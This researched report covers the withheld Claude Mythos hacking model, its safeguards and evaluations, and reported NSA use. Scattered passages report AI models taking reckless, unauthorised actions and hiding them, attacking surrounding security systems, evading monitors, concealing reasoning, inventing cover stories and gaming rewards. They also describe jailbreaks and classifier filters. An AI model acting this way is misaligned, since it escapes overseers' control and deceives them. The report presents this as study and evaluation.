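# AI models withheld from the public but used by intelligence agencies

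## What it means to hold a model to two standards

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the general public because it was so good at breaking into software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out Anthropic's plan for companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations, to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Twelve days later Axios reported in *Scoop*, citing two unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was also using the model, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters relayed the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

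A dual standard is a rule or practice that lets a security agency use a model that others may not obtain. The term does not imply hypocrisy. States let soldiers carry weapons that civilians may not, and most people accept that there are good reasons for this. Whether similar exceptions for AI models are justified depends a good deal on what the danger is supposed to be and who decided to make the exception.

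The NSA was not the only exception, since a bank and several cloud companies also had Mythos Preview. The NSA's access stood out because nobody had announced it and because Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model. Most of the other organisations were using it to scan their own systems for security holes.

### How developers offer a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can become good at hacking without being built for it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking, and that the skill came out of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer therefore can't easily sell a model's programming ability while withholding its hacking ability. A restriction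 on a frontier model can also remain in force after the model is no longer among the most capable.

Physically, a model is a very large file of numbers, its weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. Anthropic's customers do not normally hold that file. They send text to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, and they get text back. (Some other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can restrict access in any useful sense.)

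General release means offering a model to any paying customer or member of the public. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for ordinary users, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Restricted access means offering a model only to named organisations that the developer, the government or both have approved. Mythos Preview began this way with roughly 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, each of which had to meet the company's requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October, security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that a later version, Mythos 5.2, went into AWS GovCloud in December. This is a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive US government work, where, according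 to the article, public-sector security teams can use the model once Anthropic has verified them.

A classified installation is a model running on the networks where a government keeps its secrets. Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on such networks in the United States. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. The briefing also lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in defence and national security agencies. Anyone can sign up for Fable 5 and see how it behaves, but almost nobody outside government can do this with a model on a classified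 network.

However developers offer a model, they usually add safeguards against dangerous requests: training, filters and monitoring. Training makes the model more likely to refuse. The filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs that check the traffic and block what the training fails to prevent. Developers can also run a model without these safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a public account of the model's abilities and risks published with the announcement, mentions a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards and that the company uses in some of its tests.

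A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. No developer seems to have prevented jailbreaks entirely. In a December 2025 report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested still had weaknesses.

Because safeguards can be removed separately, a developer can apply two standards to the same model by changing only its safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with filters against hacking and questions on sensitive biology. On the same day, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Under the October tiers, qualifying security teams likewise get Anthropic's most capable models with less blocking. The privilege in these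 cases is largely a wider range of tasks that the model will perform.

### Flaws, fixes and break-ins

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, and an exploit is the code that does this. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists.

One of the zero-days Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues trace it to the code that tracks which pieces of data have arrived over a connection. An attacker could send an acknowledgement with a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. The system then treated two contradictory conditions as both true, tried to write to an invalid memory address, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way. Anthropic told the maintainers, who issued a patch, so the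 flaw is no longer a zero-day.

A publicly known software flaw remains a problem for devices that haven't been patched. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than undisclosed flaws, because the patch shows attackers where to look.

Someone who finds a zero-day can tell the software's maker, so that a fix can go out to everyone, or keep quiet and have a way into every machine that runs the software. Keeping quiet also leaves machines on the finder's own side vulnerable. A software company has little reason to keep quiet about holes in its own products, but an intelligence agency sometimes has a reason to.

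Defensive cyber work means testing and protecting one's own systems, or a client's with permission, while an offensive cyber operation means breaking into or disrupting someone else's. The techniques overlap almost completely. Penetration testing, one of the tasks that Anthropic expected its partners to carry out, is an attack that the system's owner has ordered. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

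On the defensive side, the consulting firm Booz Allen told Anthropic's pilot programme that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight live systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days, and that a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. This is the firm's own account, as reported by unwire.hk. Similar work on a foreign ministry's systems would be espionage. The difference is who owns the systems and whether the owner has given permission, and a filter that reads only the text of a request often can't check either.

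The NSA, which belongs to both the Pentagon and the US intelligence community, does both defensive and offensive work. It describes itself as the leader of the US government's work in cryptology, which covers signals intelligence (the collection of foreign communications and other electronic signals) and cybersecurity, and it also "enables computer network operations". Its recruiting page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, lists "combined defense and offense operations" under cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card says Mythos Preview goes to partners "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". The meaning of that condition is fairly clear for a bank but much less clear for the NSA. By June, Ferreira (2026) had relayed a claim, in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, that the agency had used the model offensively.

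The UK's AI Security Institute has a different job, as a government body that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. It had early access to Mythos Preview for that purpose, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *That Mythos moment*. The institute has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden "flag", while others simulate a whole attack. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which the model had to attack a mock corporate network, a 32-step job that staff think would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to conclude that Mythos Preview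 could break into well-defended systems.

Giving an evaluator access looks like a much smaller exception than giving a spy agency access. In Britain the two overlap somewhat. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute.

### What "dangerous" can mean

People who call a model dangerous may mean different things, and an exception for an intelligence agency addresses each of those concerns differently.

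Misuse is harm done by a person who uses the model as a tool. The worry with Mythos Preview was that it would give expert skills to people who lack them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. An agency exception addresses this worry by limiting access to a known user. The NSA is a government agency rather than an anonymous criminal, and it had expert hackers long before Mythos. The exception leaves open what the NSA itself will do with the model, and to whom.

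Theft is a separate worry, because a model can be safe with everyone who is supposed to have it and still be stolen. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, out of reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. A thief who steals a login can do less, because the developer can cut it off. Something like this milder case may already have happened. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised users reached the restricted model in April through a third-party contractor, but this entry in the OECD's incident database is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence for the details. Protection against theft depends on an agency's security, not its good intentions. Each additional organisation with access is another place where a login or a copy can leak, although an agency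 experienced in guarding secrets may do better than most.

An unsanctioned action is a harmful step that a model takes without its user having asked for it, and it can happen without anyone having bad intentions. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare cases in which the model took "reckless" and excessive measures to finish a difficult task. In a few cases, earlier versions appeared to hide that they had done so. Anthropic judged the overall risk from such behaviour to be very low, but higher than for its previous models. An exception for an agency does not address this danger directly, because a user's security clearance does not change the model's tendencies. The exception does change what the model can access when something goes wrong and how closely people monitor it.

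### Where a dual standard comes from

In the simplest case, a developer withholds a model from the public but gives some organisations access. Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the standard example. The intelligence agency is then a customer, at least on paper, and the developer can refuse it access or attach conditions.

A government can also restrict everyone else's access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, and the department lifted the order on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service. During those weeks, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the restrictions had affected even the NSA.

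Finally, a law can exempt the state through a national security exemption, a clause that puts security or intelligence uses outside the law's scope. If a statute forbids anyone to run a powerful model that has not passed certain tests, but exempts the intelligence services, an agency may run a model that no company may. This requires no developer to choose the agency as a customer and no official to weigh the particular case.

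These sources often mix. Anthropic, for example, collaborated with the US government to choose the small group that got Mythos 5. It still helps to identify which source is mainly responsible in each case, partly because some are much easier to undo than others. Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a public model of the same class in about two months, and the Commerce Department's order lasted 18 days. A clause in a statute, however, generally stays until a legislature amends it.

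Anthropic is also an example of the reverse case. It sells Claude to the public and, by its own count, to around 500 American government organisations (*Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, Business Today, 2026). The Pentagon, however, keeps Claude out of defence contracts under a supply-chain risk designation, which a federal appeals court upheld in September (*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, ABC News, 2026).

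## How a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to sell

Six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely, the company announced that it would not sell the model. Staff had seen signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, they spent 24 hours checking an early version before allowing wide internal use, mainly to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. It passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Further testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

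### What Anthropic tested

The standard hacking tests had become too easy to be very useful. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public collection, and it solved every one in all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in a real program and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one try at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model.

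The company's security researchers therefore tested the model on software that people use. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in effect, to find a security hole. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then worked down the list, reading the code and running the program to check for suspected bugs. A final copy reviewed each report and threw out the trivial ones. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

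Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, the step after finding a flaw. Anthropic gave it 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn a crash into code that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere, with five attempts from each starting point. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

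This test was easier than attacking a real Firefox user. Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, which confines hostile code from a web page, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Carlini and colleagues also describe a separate case in which the model chained four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability to assemble complete attacks worried them most and was one of the main reasons for not releasing the model generally.

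Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers, so the company published hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and once the document is released, anyone can confirm that the two match. Publishing hashes stops Anthropic from inventing findings later, but it doesn't show that the flaws are serious. The evidence for that comes from hired experts, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. From this review, Anthropic projected more than a thousand critical flaws. The projection assumes that the 198 reports were typical, which is questionable because the company sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first.

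Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, found that an early version of the model could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control network. It also failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### What the policy required

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the policy requires the company to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed. The discussion in the system card covers four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the automation of research. Anthropic judged all of them low or very low. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it sold the model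 to everyone.

Hacking is not one of the four. Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". So the company could apparently have sold Mythos Preview without breaking its own policy, and chose not to. Anthropic deserves credit for going further than its rules required. But because the rules didn't cover the danger that arose, different managers, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have sold the model without violating them.

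Even where the policy did apply, much depended on judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that the model reached the top of many of its most concrete tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trend lines and its own staff's impressions. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model affects the company's risk assessment.

The main argument for withholding the model was that it would give defenders time to fix the most important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to see if it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers to some extent, as people had feared, but they are now a basic tool of defence. The researchers expect AI models to eventually become one too, after a difficult period in which attackers might benefit more.

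### Project Glasswing

The design of Project Glasswing follows from this reasoning. Its launch partners, such as Amazon Web Services, Google and the Linux Foundation, run or maintain software that many others depend on. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

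Anthropic monitored these partners' hacking requests but did not block them, because penetration testers need to do some of this work. Its classifiers sorted suspicious traffic into uses that are almost never innocent (such as writing a computer worm), sometimes innocent (such as developing an exploit), and usually innocent (such as looking for vulnerabilities). Anthropic left its biological weapons filters on for these partners.

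By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic then added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. It also reported that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting the fixes installed. This suggests that a head start measured in weeks would not be enough.

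### What the British tests add

The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which designed its own tests. Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level puzzles 73% of the time; no model could solve them before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network in three of ten attempts, completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so these figures probably understate what a patient attacker could do with it. They could also overstate the danger, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model started with access to the network.

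Mythos Preview failed a separate simulation called Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A judgment about Mythos Preview in April therefore applied to a considerably weaker model than the version that shared its name soon afterwards.

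### One model for two groups of users

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. The company describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. It also planned another arrangement, for life scientists:

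| Users | What happens to risky requests |
|---|---|
| Anyone (Fable 5) | Requests about hacking, and most about biology and chemistry, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | The model answers hacking requests itself |
| Selected life scientists (planned) | The model answers biology and chemistry requests, but the hacking safeguards stay on |

Fable 5 also hands over requests that look like distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

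In Anthropic's own tests, the safety classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. Participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps all traffic for 30 days to help with this.

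The restrictions also affect legitimate users. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fall back to the weaker model, but most of a biologist's questions do. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

I think "too dangerous to sell" is shorthand for a judgment about a model, its safeguards and its users together, so changing any one of them can change the answer. The main risk with Fable 5 is that its filters fail and give a stranger something close to Mythos 5. With Mythos 5, the main risk is that Anthropic trusts the wrong organisation, or that a trusted one loses control of its access. Anthropic kept this split for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it says have the strongest hacking abilities of any model it has released.

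### OpenAI's version of the decision

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for hacking ability. OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until safeguards have reduced the risks enough. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model is rated Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

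OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out this rating for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave Astra the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploit writing, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, a barrier that Anthropic's Firefox test had left out, and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

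OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, so in practice the rating placed conditions on the sale but did not prevent it. A small group of testers got the strongest hacking functions, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Everyone else got a model that refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol, with further filters and monitoring to catch what the model let through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

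This is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but OpenAI was more explicit that choosing customers carefully deals with only part of the problem. It treats misuse and unsanctioned actions by the model as separate dangers. To test for unsanctioned actions, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to.

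OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September, the company shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Restricting access to approved customers would not have fixed this problem.

### Whether "too dangerous" was marketing

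Calling a product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good. After the British tests, The Decoder, a technology news site, asked whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

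AISI had no product to sell, and it found a large improvement in tests it designed itself, so any charge that Anthropic made the abilities up is wrong. The sceptics have a better case when they question how far ahead Anthropic was. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. In June, Anthropic was still predicting that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, but by these results at least one was already close.

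I'm less convinced by the argument that relies on the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February, so GPT-5.5 presumably came with filters. That makes it more comparable to Fable 5 than to the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners used, which didn't block hacking requests. Nobody has offered a model like that to the public, so we can only guess how much harm it would do.

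The later widening of access doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release these abilities generally once it had the safeguards, and it later did. But a company using scarcity to build demand would have behaved in much the same way, and would also have cut the price by more than half, as Anthropic did in June. The fact that looks worst for the company is that only a week passed between its saying that adequate safeguards did not exist and its selling a model on the strength of them. Overall, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the headlines, which is that in April, Mythos Preview was too risky to sell without filters that Anthropic had not yet finished.

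### Models that nobody can buy

By November, some people inside the companies doubted that filters would be enough for the next models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. People were arguing about whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem was fixable. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

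The anonymous sources described specific technical worries, though they may have exaggerated, and outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story. OpenAI's findings about Astra are similar but less dramatic.

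OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI had reached a similar view after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

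A developer can benefit a lot from a model without selling it. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. One option under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through narrower products. The developers' employees would then have the fullest access.

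## How the NSA came to use Claude Mythos

The NSA seems to have had Mythos Preview before the White House had settled whether government agencies could use it at all. In mid-April, agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal departments run, whether they could have the model. The office replied that it was looking into the matter. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes talks between the White House and Anthropic over the terms, and cites two unnamed sources who thought that agencies might get access in the coming weeks. On 19 April, Axios reported that the NSA already had it. According to one of Axios' sources, the NSA was among the Glasswing participants that Anthropic had not announced. (Anthropic had announced only 12 of about 40.)

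Almost everything known about this access comes from anonymous sources. When reporters asked about it in April and June, Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA either declined or didn't reply. It is still fairly safe to say that the NSA had the model, because several news organisations reported it, though their sources may overlap, and in June a senator publicly described test results that he said came from the agency's director. Reports of how the NSA used the model are less certain, especially those about offensive use.

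### Who had the model in April

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain risk designation. An administration official told Axios that the April talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive, and sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon. The NSA apparently had the model while the Treasury was still negotiating for it, and one of Axios' sources said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too.

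The same administration official said that "All the intel agencies use Anthropic." The official was referring to the company's products in general, and Claude had been on classified networks since 2024, so the remark doesn't establish that the CIA, for example, had Mythos.

Axios reported on 21 April, again citing two unnamed sources, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model. CISA is the civilian agency that helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves against hackers. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos Preview could do. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government, was reportedly testing the model.

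Anthropic's main argument for restricting access was that defenders needed a head start, so CISA was an odd agency to leave out. Limited capacity at CISA could explain the omission, without anyone having decided to put offence first. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed it down. CISA may have gained access later, since these reports only describe the situation in April.

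### From the NSA's own systems to foreign networks

The first use of Mythos that the press attributed to the NSA was fairly harmless. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) says that the agency was scanning its own systems for weaknesses. This claim had little support in April. Axios had said this only about other organisations, and later articles may have extended it to the NSA. Better support came in June, when officials described tests on the government's internal networks.

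By 1 May the NSA was also looking for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to Curry, who cites officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The agency compared Mythos with its existing tools, and the model's speed and efficiency reportedly impressed the testers. The officials did not say what flaws the model had found, or whether the NSA already knew about them.

This second use is harder to classify than the first. The NSA almost certainly runs Microsoft products, so it has a defensive reason to look for holes in them. Foreign governments run them too, so the same search could give the agency ways into their networks. Whether the search is defensive or offensive depends on what the NSA does with the flaws it finds, and the officials didn't tell Bloomberg that either. Microsoft was also a Glasswing partner and could search its own code with the same model, so any flaw that Mythos found easily for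 the NSA might not have stayed useful for long.

The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen "forward-deployed" engineers inside the NSA, where they guided the agency's use of Mythos and customised the model for particular applications. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, and argued that these adversaries were probably using AI systems of their own. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

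Some headlines went further. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as the targets in its full headline, but its text says only that the model could be used to break into networks there. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says more cautiously that the agency is exploring offensive uses. All three articles say it is unclear whether the engineers or the model took part in live operations.

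Much of the work on an offensive operation happens before anyone touches the target. Hackers can get a copy of the software a foreign ministry uses, find a flaw in it, write an exploit and rehearse the attack on a mock network, without leaving their own building. Mythos is good at these steps, so Anthropic's engineers could have contributed a great deal to the NSA's offensive work without being present at any break-in. If the reports about the customising are right, the lack of proof about live operations is little comfort to someone who objects to the company helping with espionage. It matters more to someone who worries that the model might do something unexpected on a real foreign network.

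Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee in April that the United States must use AI "to its full potential across the range of cyber operations". Her testimony makes the Financial Times report more plausible, but it was about AI in general and doesn't confirm any particular use of Mythos.

New York Times reporting from August gives the most detail about foreign targets. In Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish-language article based on that reporting, current and former officials describe critical tests of whether Mythos could hack highly protected foreign networks. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, an English summary, adds that the NSA was looking for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

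The officials' descriptions don't make clear whether the NSA was preparing for an operation or had already begun one. Testing a model's ability to hack a foreign network on a replica of that network would be preparation. If the NSA was probing the real networks for weaknesses, many people would say that an operation had begun, because reconnaissance is its first stage. Hindustan Times also reports that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an experimental basis, despite the Pentagon's wider restrictions on Anthropic. The word "experimental" suggests that the NSA wasn't using Mythos routinely in operations, though it could also just be the label that made an exception to the ban easier to approve.

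### The test on classified systems

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models before release. The Economist later quoted the remark, and people on social media turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

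*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press (AP) report carried by KIRO 7, relies on an unnamed US official. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a joint testing exercise through Project Glasswing. The model found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during this exercise, and there was no outside breach. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit the vulnerabilities in that time.

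Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article that made Warner's remark famous, said that it would be a mistake to read the quote literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. According to DiMolfetta, Joshi later wrote that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

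The accounts differ most over whether the model broke in, as in Warner's version, or only found places where someone might, as in the AP's. The AP's version is easy to believe, because Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in well-studied software quickly and cheaply. Warner's version would be a much stronger result than the published tests support. In the first British evaluation, the model failed to complete most of its attacks on an undefended mock network. A skilled red team that knows its own networks and uses the model alongside other tools could do better, but the team would then deserve part of the credit.

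All of these people have a stake in the story. Warner wanted new rules for AI models and was repeating a secondhand account. The officials who corrected him had an obvious interest in making classified systems look less fragile. Rudd could settle the matter, but the NSA declined to comment to the AP. Until someone publishes the results, it is reasonable to believe that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in classified systems, and to treat "almost all" as unproven.

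The model version is also uncertain. Straight Arrow says Warner's claim was about Anthropic's latest model, but Mythos 5 had launched only two days before he spoke. Unless the NSA had early access, the test probably used Mythos Preview.

The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Breached 'Almost All' Classified Systems in Hours* cites several unnamed outside experts who cautioned that an authorised internal test is not the same as an AI model independently hacking live classified networks. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models for security audits.

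This letter doesn't directly contradict Warner. If the signatories were right, other models might have found the same weaknesses in the classified systems, which would be worse for the government. The signatories were also asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the models' abilities were.

### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department issued its order on foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The order was meant to keep the models away from foreigners, but it also hurt the NSA, which employs US citizens.

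DiMolfetta's account of what happened inside the agency comes from two unnamed people. One said some analysts learned on Friday 19 June, a week after the order, that they would lose access. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The official who spoke to Joshi said the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

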